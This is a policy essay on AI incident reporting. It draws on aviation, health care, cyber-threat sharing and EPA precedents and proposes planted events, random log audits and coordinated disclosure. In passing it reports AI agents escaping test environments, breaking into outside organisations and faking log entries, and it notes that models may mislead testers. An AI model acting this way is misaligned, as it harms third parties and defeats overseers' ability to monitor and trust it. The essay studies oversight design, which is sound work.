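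A plaintiff suing an AI company might never obtain the company's documents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks favour existing liability law over new rules. But it remains unsettled whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an AI agent does, and courts can dismiss a claim with no clear legal basis before the company has to produce any documents. When a case settles, the terms often keep the documents secret.

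Congressional committees can demand documents without having suffered harm themselves. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) tracks promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate technology companies, including AI developers.

Fear of lawsuits can also stop people from writing things down. A 2008 presentation at General Motors listed 69 words that employees should avoid in reports. One was "defect", which it suggested replacing with "does not perform to design". By then GM had sold many cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags.

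McGregor thinks AI companies have a similar incentive, which has grown since a jury held Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case in March 2026. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Engineers would learn from this, but it could also keep useful evidence from injured people. GovAI recommends a duty to preserve logs, which would at least save the raw evidence.

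Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed reporting system reduces the risk of litigation. A company that reported incidents and acted on the lessons could show a court that it had behaved reasonably. This is a good argument for companies that fix their problems, but a company that records a danger and does nothing will be worse off for having the record, so it has the most reason not to keep one.

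Insurers can ask for information before anyone gets hurt, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with INPO's grades. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. An insurer could similarly ask an AI developer how it isolates agents during tests, and refuse to pay if the answer was false. But insurers usually keep what they learn private, and they can also decline to cover the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered American insurers optional exclusions for generative AI.

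### Candour, dangerous details and a compromise

Critics of publicity reply that companies will write less honestly for the public and that published details can help attackers. These objections are strong against publishing a full investigation but much weaker against publishing basic facts. A developer doesn't need to be especially candid to state the date of a break-in, and the date is of little use to an attacker once the developer has closed the security gap.

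The chemical industry offers a precedent for sharing details that are dangerous to publish. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments led to rules requiring plants to describe their worst possible accidents, including how far a toxic cloud might spread. The FBI and others worried that terrorists could use the descriptions to choose targets. In 1999 Congress restricted online publication, but people could still read the descriptions in federal reading rooms, where they could take notes but not make copies. Outside researchers could get similar access to the more sensitive parts of AI incident reports.

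A common compromise is to keep the reports confidential and publish the lessons, as California will do in a limited way with its anonymised annual totals. This works well for near misses, because other engineers need to know about the weakness more than they need to know whose it was. But an anonymised total doesn't help customers choose a more careful supplier or victims find out whom to sue.

Incidents should be treated differently once they affect someone outside the company. If an agent breaks into another organisation, the developer should tell the victim immediately and soon afterwards publish its own name, the date and the type of damage. Its engineers' analysis of the causes could stay confidential for longer. Some victims will want to stay anonymous, as the government bodies in the visa case did, but the developer can name itself in a public notice without naming the victim.

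## Do protection and compulsion produce more reports, and truer ones?

Governments have tried both legal protection and compulsory reporting, and the results provide a rough test of whether either produces more reports. Many of these results are only counts of reports received. The most useful come from cases where someone also worked out how many events there were to report.

### Denmark's aviation law

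In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports, and the airlines complained. Christensen (2007), who was one of the authority's directors, shows in *Learning from Incidents* that the number of reports fell by half between 1996 and 1998.

Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and barred them from using a report to prosecute the person who filed it. According to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, reporters had immunity only if they filed within 72 hours and the event did not involve an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

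Over the next two years, pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase lasted, and by March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, or about 3,700 a year.

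The controllers' figures include losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Danish controllers reported 15 of these in the year before the law and 40 to 50 in the year after. The actual number probably didn't triple in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving about two-thirds of these events unreported.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Denmark changed so much at once. The air traffic service also briefed its controllers thoroughly and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who told reporters what came of their reports. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the duty, the immunity, the secrecy and the feedback. Pilots may also have been filing unusually few reports before the change. If their reports were still at half the 1996 level when the law took effect, a rise of 75% would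 have left them about an eighth below the 1996 level.

The drop after 1997 is better evidence about secrecy because Denmark had not changed anyone's duty to report, but it rests on only two annual totals. FlightGlobal reported that an official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, also blamed poor reporting on the lack of legal protection in most European states, but this is the official's explanation rather than a measured effect.

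### Cyber-threat sharing shrank under legal protection

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing system, which began in 2016, lets companies and agencies exchange technical details of attacks automatically and for free. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that used the system, and its protections stayed the same until the law lapsed in October 2025. Even so, participation fell by almost two-thirds after 2020.

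| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators shared (millions) | 1.7 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audited the system in 2024, using its records for 2021 and 2022. DHS OIG attributed the decline partly to the lack of any strategy for recruiting participants. FedScoop adds that a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators had stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns".

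The follow-up audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that volume had recovered almost completely in 2024. But one security company, which joined that March, supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. The total is therefore a very poor measure of how willing the other 104 participants were to share.

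DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in the overall quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even as the number of indicators rose to its peak.

These audits show that legal protection isn't enough to keep companies sharing, but not what would have happened without it. GAO takes a more favourable view of the law, pointing out that companies and other outside organisations previously had no readily available way to share threat information. Some companies may also have moved to other channels. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all private organisations. The participants they interviewed found the system useful, but dissatisfied ones may not have replied.

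The lapse in October 2025 was a more direct test. About a month in, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the agency that runs the system, said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Andersen wanted Congress to renew the law, so he had a reason to point out any fall. But he gave no figures, and a month is a short time. Companies could also hope for retroactive protection, which senators had already proposed.

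MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations told Congress in November 2026 that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. The 2025 lapse gives that argument little support. The Act lapsed again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The agency could settle much of the question by publishing how many organisations contributed each month around the two lapses.

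Compulsory reporting of cyber incidents can't provide a comparison yet. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring it, but the final rule, which sets a 72-hour deadline, probably won't take effect until early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

### Hospitals and nursing homes miss reports they must make

The best measurements of compulsory reporting come from American health care, because medical records and hospital bills show what happened whether or not anyone reported it.

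The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had clinicians review the records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The reviewers found 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. Hospitals answered for 266 cases. They had recorded 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%, while the other 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

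HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that in many of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm or said that they didn't normally record such events. Fear of punishment therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason these events go unrecorded, and a promise of immunity would do little to get them recorded.

Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 patient harm events they had recorded, but the hospitals reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) attributes much of the underreporting to confusion about the rules. One hospital, for example, didn't report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, although the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

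The duty probably had some effect, since hospitals reported a third of the events they were required to report and only 9% of the others. They also reported more of the events covered by federal rules, which threaten a hospital's Medicare payments, than of those covered by state rules (four of nine compared with one of eight). These numbers are too small to support much. The inspector general also counted an event as unreported if the hospital didn't know.

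The law that protects reports to patient safety organisations from lawsuits also kept those reports out of the study's figures. Strong confidentiality can therefore make its own effects hard to study.

Falls in nursing homes provide a larger sample. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared the homes' compulsory assessments of residents with hospital bills. Between July 2022 and June 2023, homes left nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury out of the assessments. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for nursing home residents, adds that large, for-profit and chain-owned homes omitted the most. The government uses the assessments to publish a rate of serious falls for each home, so a home that leaves falls out looks safer than one that reports them.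 Ranking AI developers by the number of incidents they report could favor those that underreport in the same way.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between birds and airliners are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, even though reporting is mostly voluntary.

| Event | Duty to report | Share reported | Source of the true number |
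|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft | Mostly voluntary | 91% | Statistical estimate |
| Serious falls in nursing homes | Compulsory | 57% | Hospital bills |
| Serious falls among home health patients | Compulsory | 45% | Hospital bills |
| Reportable harm that hospitals had recorded | Compulsory | 33% (5 of 15) | Clinicians' review of records |

The home health figure comes from a 2023 study summarised in slides by LTCCC (2026). The rows measure different things, so the exact gaps between them mean little. But a nursing home that reports a broken hip may well be admitting fault, unlike a pilot who reports a bird strike. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that wildlife strike reporting also benefits from overlapping sources. Air traffic service staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another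 7% submitted by others.

### Who confesses to the EPA?

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the law professor Jodi Short and the business professor Michael Toffel compared facilities that disclosed violations under the EPA's audit policy, which offers smaller fines in return, with facilities that didn't. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

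The main weakness of this result is that regulators don't choose which facilities to visit at random. They tend to visit those with problems, which have more to report. Short and Toffel adjusted for differences between facilities, but no adjustment can remove this bias completely.

Companies may also disclose mainly minor violations. In a 2004 paper, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency had found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved missing paperwork than pollution.

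In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Short and Toffel found that regulators inspected companies less after they reported their own violations, and that the companies' legal compliance and environmental performance improved. Fewer inspections can lower the number of recorded violations even if companies behave no better, so the improvement in environmental performance is stronger evidence that they did.

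Their 2010 study of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003, found an exception. Companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators watched them closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. A regulator that rewards self-reporting with less scrutiny may therefore be making a mistake when the company has a poor record.

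Protection has its best record of increasing reports among individuals who fear for their licences, as in Denmark. The health care studies show that a large share of serious events can go unreported even when reporting is mandatory. For companies, the EPA evidence suggests that protection and inspection work better together. This agrees with the economic model in which leniency attracts confessions only if staying silent is risky.

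### Why a rising count may be good news

As with NASA's aviation reports, the number of AI incident reports depends on more than how many incidents happen:

reports = events × share detected × share of detected events reported

In this invented example, a change in any one of the three doubles the number of reports.

| | Events | Detected | Reported once detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
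| Starting point | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| More failures | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Better detection | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Greater candour | 100 | 20% | 100% | 20 |

Something like the third row happened in American hospitals. Their systems recorded 14% of harm events in a study of patients from 2008 and at least 35% in the study of 2018. Over the same decade, the share of Medicare patients harmed by their care hardly changed, going from 27% to 25%. An official who saw only the data from the hospitals' systems could have concluded that harm had more than doubled. HHS OIG could tell that recording had increased, rather than harm, because its reviewers had read the patients' records.

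Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, are harder to interpret. The aviation authority ran a campaign about them in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. Greater awareness probably caused the early rise. The later fall looks like a real improvement, because people across Danish aviation were still filing plenty of reports, but private pilots may have lost interest in reporting incursions.

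At least part of the wave of AI incidents in summer 2026 came from better detection, since OpenAI and Anthropic found several of them by searching old test runs. A rise in events that are hard to overlook, such as break-ins that victims report, should worry a regulator more than a rise in minor events. After the law, Denmark's air traffic controllers filed 65 times as many reports overall, but only about three times as many reports of lost separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

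### What exposes a false or partial report

Many CyberTipline reports are true but useless. A report can also be wrong because the company lied or was mistaken.

Penalties for false statements deal mainly with lies. In the United States, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Such laws would probably not have helped with OpenAI's mistaken assurance to Services Australia about credentials, because no public evidence shows that the company knew the truth at the time.

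Preserved logs can expose both lies and mistakes if nobody has altered them. An easy way to protect them is for the developer to calculate a cryptographic hash of each day's logs and send it to an outside body. Unlike the hashes that companies use to match terrorist videos, a cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. The outside body learns nothing about the contents, but an investigator can later recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with, so this check would not have caught the entries that OpenAI's agents faked.

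Reports from victims provide an independent check on developers' reports, as hospital bills did for nursing homes. They can also help estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Suppose developers report 30 break-ins by AI agents, victims report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported 60% of the break-ins that victims reported. If they report the same share of all break-ins, the total is about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 38 different break-ins, so nobody reported about 12.

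Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other, which is doubtful for AI. A noisy break-in is easier for both sides to notice, so the estimate will usually be too low. Near misses have no victims, so the method can't count them.

Independent investigators can correct a sincere but wrong account of an incident's causes, as METR did with OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended a permanent board for this work and suggested collecting technical data automatically, which would leave companies less discretion over what to send.

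In November 2026, House Republicans introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the government's cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-related ones, but only after a majority vote to open each investigation. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. Many control incidents that hurt nobody would probably not qualify, so the board would leave most of a developer's reports unchecked.

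### Planted events and random audits

A scheme could measure detection and candour directly by planting a known number of events. For example, an auditor might feed a developer's monitoring system harmless, fake records of an agent escaping, and tell only one or two executives. The developer's staff would treat the records as real, and the body that receives the reports would remove the planted events from its statistics.

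Suppose the auditor plants 50 events, the staff notice 30, and the company reports 24 of them. The company detects 60% of events and reports 80% of what it detects, so 48% of all events reach the authorities. If it also reports 48 real events, the true number is probably about 100. If the count rises the next year, planting events again can show whether the detection rate or the reporting rate has changed.

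American airports have used a similar test of detection. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers got banned items past security screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have calculated that failure rate from the number of items screeners caught.

Planted events have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next kind of escape will look like. If the planted events are too easy to spot, the company will seem more vigilant than it is. Staff who know about the programme might also dismiss a real alarm as a drill, so the rules would have to require a full response to every alarm.

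Random audits avoid the problem of imitation because they look for real events. An outside team draws runs at random from a developer's logs, searches them, and compares what it finds with what the developer has reported. But serious events are rare. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about one break-in per 23,500 test runs, a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain no break-in about 96% of the time. Auditors would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

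AI models can read that many logs, but not reliably, as METR found at OpenAI. Auditors could measure the models' reliability by hiding known escapes in the sample and counting how many the models miss.

They could also search a larger share of the riskiest runs, such as those with internet access or an earlier alarm, and adjust the estimate for the oversampling. The sample should also include runs that the company has already cleared, as OpenAI's response to the 27 June alarm shows.

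## How far the precedents fit advanced AI

Planted events and random audits can show how much an AI developer reports, but not whether a body designed for reactors or airliners would suit AI. Each precedent depended on conditions in its own industry, and AI developers meet some of those conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Precedent that met it | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
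| One company's accident harms all | Nuclear power | Partly |
| Outsiders can see failures | Aviation | Sometimes |
| Failures fall into known types | Aviation | A few do |
| The companies are few and stable | Nuclear power | Few, but not stable |
| Foreign companies can join | Nuclear power, aviation | Very little so far |
| Lessons don't help rivals compete | Nuclear power | Depends on the lesson |

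### Does one company's accident hurt the others?

American utilities founded INPO because they feared the consequences of one another's accidents. AI developers have some reason to share this fear. Hoefer recounts that the White House's October demand for immediate disclosure followed Anthropic's incidents but applied to every developer.

Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they gained no customers when another company was disgraced. An AI developer, by contrast, can win business when a rival's model embarrasses the rival. Developers' common interest is probably strong when the risk is a catastrophe, which could bring strict regulation for all of them, and weak when it is a false tip to the police.

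### Can outsiders see the failure?

AI has no way of detecting incidents that is as dependable as air traffic controllers' radar. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Even a developer that sees the traffic may misread it. In a comment on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores describes how a cloud firewall detected ROME, an AI agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training, trying to get out. The training team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. The team traced the activity to its own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. Cloud providers may therefore be AI's closest equivalent to radar operators, though they would often need the developer's records to interpret what they saw.

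Governments have a better view of what models can do. In May 2026 the US testing centre, now called CAISSI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers could give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government could take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that the centre had carried out more than 40 assessments by then.

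These tests show what a model can do, but not whether an incident has happened, such as an agent escaping from a training run. Radar operators also don't have to worry about aircraft misleading them, whereas Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

### Are the failures of known types?

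NASA's analysts code aviation reports with a standard set of terms, but the AI field still disagrees about terminology. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident but leaves each organisation to devise its own severity scores, so one developer could rate an incident "severe" and another rate a similar one "moderate". The document lists severity scoring as an area for future work.

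The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident mostly covers cases where someone lacks lawful authority or breaks a rule. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Other companies and groups asked for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, like the existing public list of software flaws. NIST slides provisionally sort AI incidents into misuse and malfunction. This is a start, but it puts a flattering chatbot in the same category as a failure in a power station.

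Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an AI incident because the system can behave differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a workshop of more than 400 people. Engineers testing a broken valve usually don't have this problem.

Statistics make sense for a few types of incident. A break-in at another organisation, for example, is a fairly clear event, and Anthropic could say how many it had found in a given number of runs. For stranger behaviour, a good narrative is more useful than a count.

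### How many companies would have to take part?

INPO's 26 utilities were a stable group because no new company could build a reactor and join the industry quickly. There are even fewer leading AI developers. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) expected most early reports of dangerous abilities to come from five to ten companies.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found a much larger number, 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes probably never came close to the frontier, so 72 overstates how many companies an intermediary would need, but it is a better guide to how many might want to catch up.

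Other developers can catch up with today's leaders because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. A coalition of today's leaders would hear of a dangerous ability when it was new, but it would not include everyone who had that ability two years later. Far more businesses deploy agents than develop models. Matias and Zhang put the number of agent tools in circulation by early 2026 in the hundreds of thousands. INPO's methods could work for the developers, but inspecting every business that deploys agents would be impossible.

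### Can foreign and open-weight developers join?

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators on both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. But Soviet and American power stations did not compete for customers, and neither government thought that sharing maintenance lessons would shift the balance of power. Governments think shared lessons about AI would shift that balance. The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues covers only the United States and leaves systems for Britain and China to later research.

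Developers of open-weight models can't report incidents they can't see or repair copies already in circulation, but they can use other companies' lessons before they release a model. Accascina argues on CircleID that if lessons stay inside a closed network, outsiders will repeat the members' mistakes and eventually expose the members to the consequences. This is a good reason to send open-weight developers warnings even if they have few incidents to contribute.

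### When a lesson helps a rival

A utility that learned better maintenance from INPO took no business from neighbouring utilities. But AI developers can't always separate safety from commercial advantage, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable too.

AI companies can cooperate where they have few secrets left to protect. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Any customer can already probe those models. The most useful warnings concern models that aren't on sale yet, but sharing them would also let rivals learn how far ahead a company is.

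#### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how that knowledge could be dangerous. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

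A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut corners and overtake it. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows full precautions.

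Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. These figures come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas.

| Teams, μ and *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

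In the first row, knowledge turns a safe race into a very dangerous one. The last row is an exception to part of the result, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is fairly low. Ignorance is still safest. Adding three teams increases the danger more than adding information does.

The model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that the smallest lead is decisive, and that all teams dislike one another equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. This kind of shared fate supposedly made nuclear utilities police one another, but the teams in the model cut corners anyway. Fear of a common disaster may not be enough to stop companies from cutting corners when they are also racing.

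*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In that case, revealing capabilities may lead companies that are far apart to compete less and companies that are close to cut corners. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how decisive a small lead is, so the 2013 result is a reason for caution but does not hold in every case.

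The warning also applies to only one kind of information. The model gives no reason to think that companies become reckless when they hear that a rival's test environment leaked. An intermediary could report the failure without the developer's name, the release date or how well the AI system performed.

### Information hazards

Risk information can do harm in other ways too, and the right precaution depends on what the information is.

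| Information | How it could do harm | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak, or a method of drawing out a dangerous ability | Attackers can copy it | Only with named testers, at least until developers have fixed the weakness |
| The fact that a model has a dangerous ability | Thieves learn which model is worth stealing, and rivals learn what is possible | Describe the ability without naming the model |
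| Details of a break-in at a developer | They may show a way to steal the model | With other security teams first, and more widely after repairs |
| A company's progress towards a new ability | Rivals may cut corners | Only with a body that doesn't compete |

The second row is easy to overlook because a report can leave out every technical detail and still help an attacker choose a target. Lara Thurnherr notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a leaked risk estimate could give someone a reason to break into a model's developer.

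O'Brien and colleagues warn that researchers may publish a discovery too early if they have no trusted place to send it. The law can also stop a company from finding out how serious a problem is. Checking whether a model can help make an illegal substance might require someone to make it, and a tester whose model derives nuclear secrets could be prosecuted for receiving them. A company that finds alarming evidence may therefore need a government laboratory to investigate further.

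A software flaw usually becomes much less sensitive once the maker has repaired it. Biological knowledge stays sensitive for longer, because nobody can fix the human body the way a maker fixes software, and a vaccine takes time to develop. So it makes sense to publish the details of an old sandbox escape that has been repaired, but to restrict those of a biological finding for years.

### Three proposals for sharing dangerous findings

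#### Sorting early signs by sensitivity

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report warning signs long before a model becomes dangerous. They break each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that a model must have first. In their example, a burglar opening a vault must be able to hold the tools before he can pick the lock.

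The proposal groups these skills into zones leading to a red line. For scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, an early zone includes reasoning about others' ability to affect it, and a later one includes lying about its abilities during tests. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute when they first found it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved through the zones, and classify it if necessary. Institutes in different countries would alert one another, if necessary with a "tearline", an intelligence term for a version of a report that omits sources and methods.

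This is earlier than European law requires. The AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. Pistillo and Stix consider this delay too long.

The scheme works best where people know the steps in advance. If one training run produced several skills at once, the early zones would give little warning. Classification would also exclude most engineers at other companies because they lack security clearances. Some developers already track a few precursors in their own safety policies, but there is no public sign that they have agreed on common zones or that any government has adopted the scheme.

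#### Three tiers for government institutes

Thurnherr's 2025 paper proposes how the British and American institutes should decide what to tell their counterparts abroad. In its proposal, the decision depends on two questions, whether the information could be a company's property and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to both is clearly no, the institutes should share the information. If the answer to either is yes, they should hold it back for now, or perhaps share it with one trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case.

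| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Incident definitions, standards for testing and risk management, testing software |
| "Gray Area" | Early research results, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, reports of cyber incidents at developers, model weights |

The top and bottom rows show a serious limit of this scheme. Governments would freely agree on what an incident is but keep the most sensitive incident reports to themselves. That is probably realistic for a large network, where an institute could lose its developers' trust through one leak, but a country without a frontier developer would depend on others to warn it.

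Government practice partly matches the first tier of Thurnherr's scheme. The US agencies published their definition of a control incident for anyone to use, and the British institute has released its testing software. Neither step shows that the governments adopted the scheme, and they have not announced a common set of tiers.

#### Coordinated disclosure

The 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues adapts a method from cybersecurity, where a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. It divides the work among three groups. Finders, such as developers and outside testers, discover a dangerous ability in an AI model. A coordinator, preferably in government, receives the report and judges its urgency. Defenders, including health agencies, other AI companies and DNA manufacturers, then act on it.

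The proposal combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from everyone else. It puts the coordinator's initial cost at about $8 million a year, for 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports. A related memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, recommended the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as coordinator.

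Congress has not created the coordinator. The bureau had proposed mandatory reporting under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Parts of the idea exist separately. Government testers examine some models before release, Gold Eagle reports software flaws to the people who can fix them, and The Vanguard USA describes the voluntary channel for control incidents. None of these is a single office that takes reports of any dangerous capability and finds the right defender.

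### A hypothetical biological finding

Suppose that on 1 March a developer's own tests show that an unreleased model gives serious help with making a biological weapon. The developer plans to release the model on 1 June, after adding safeguards.

The October 2026 channel for control incidents wouldn't cover this finding, because the model did what the tester asked. California's 15-day rule wouldn't apply either, since nobody has come to harm. A quarterly summary to the state might mention the finding, but only if the developer had assessed the risk from using the model internally. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a model. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code normally have to give the AI Office a safety report by the time the model reaches the European market. Under these rules, officials might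 hear nothing about the finding for three months.

The table compares three better arrangements. The dates are invented, and the compulsory regime is a version of the O'Brien proposal with a 72-hour deadline, which existing law doesn't impose. In the first two columns, the developer decides to report on 10 March.

| Date | Industry coalition | Public body that cannot punish | Compulsory regime |
|---|---|---|---|
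| 1 March | Only the developer knows | Only the developer knows | Only the developer knows |
| 4 March | No change | No change | The coordinator learns the type of ability, which model has it and how securely the developer stores it |
| 10 March | Biosecurity staff at member companies learn what to test for | The body's scientists see the evidence and test the model | Health and defence agencies begin checking the finding |
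| April | Members know whether their own models have the ability | Health and defence agencies learn the result, and other developers get a warning without the company's name | Other developers have to run the test, and DNA manufacturers learn what to look for in orders |
| May | Non-members still know nothing | DNA manufacturers learn what to look for in orders | The coordinator knows which other models have the ability |
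| 1 June | The public reads what the developer chooses to publish | The body may also publish a general lesson | The public also gets an official summary without dangerous details |

The coalition quickly gets practical advice to engineers at rival companies. But it leaves out the DNA manufacturers unless a member thinks to tell them, even though they may be able to stop an attacker whichever AI model he uses. It also leaves out the government laboratories that could legally confirm the finding.

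The public body reaches those defenders but can't hide a warning's source very well. There are so few frontier developers that a rival that reads an anonymous warning in April and sees a competitor postpone a release in May will probably guess that the competitor sent it. The warning could then set off the race that the 2013 model describes.

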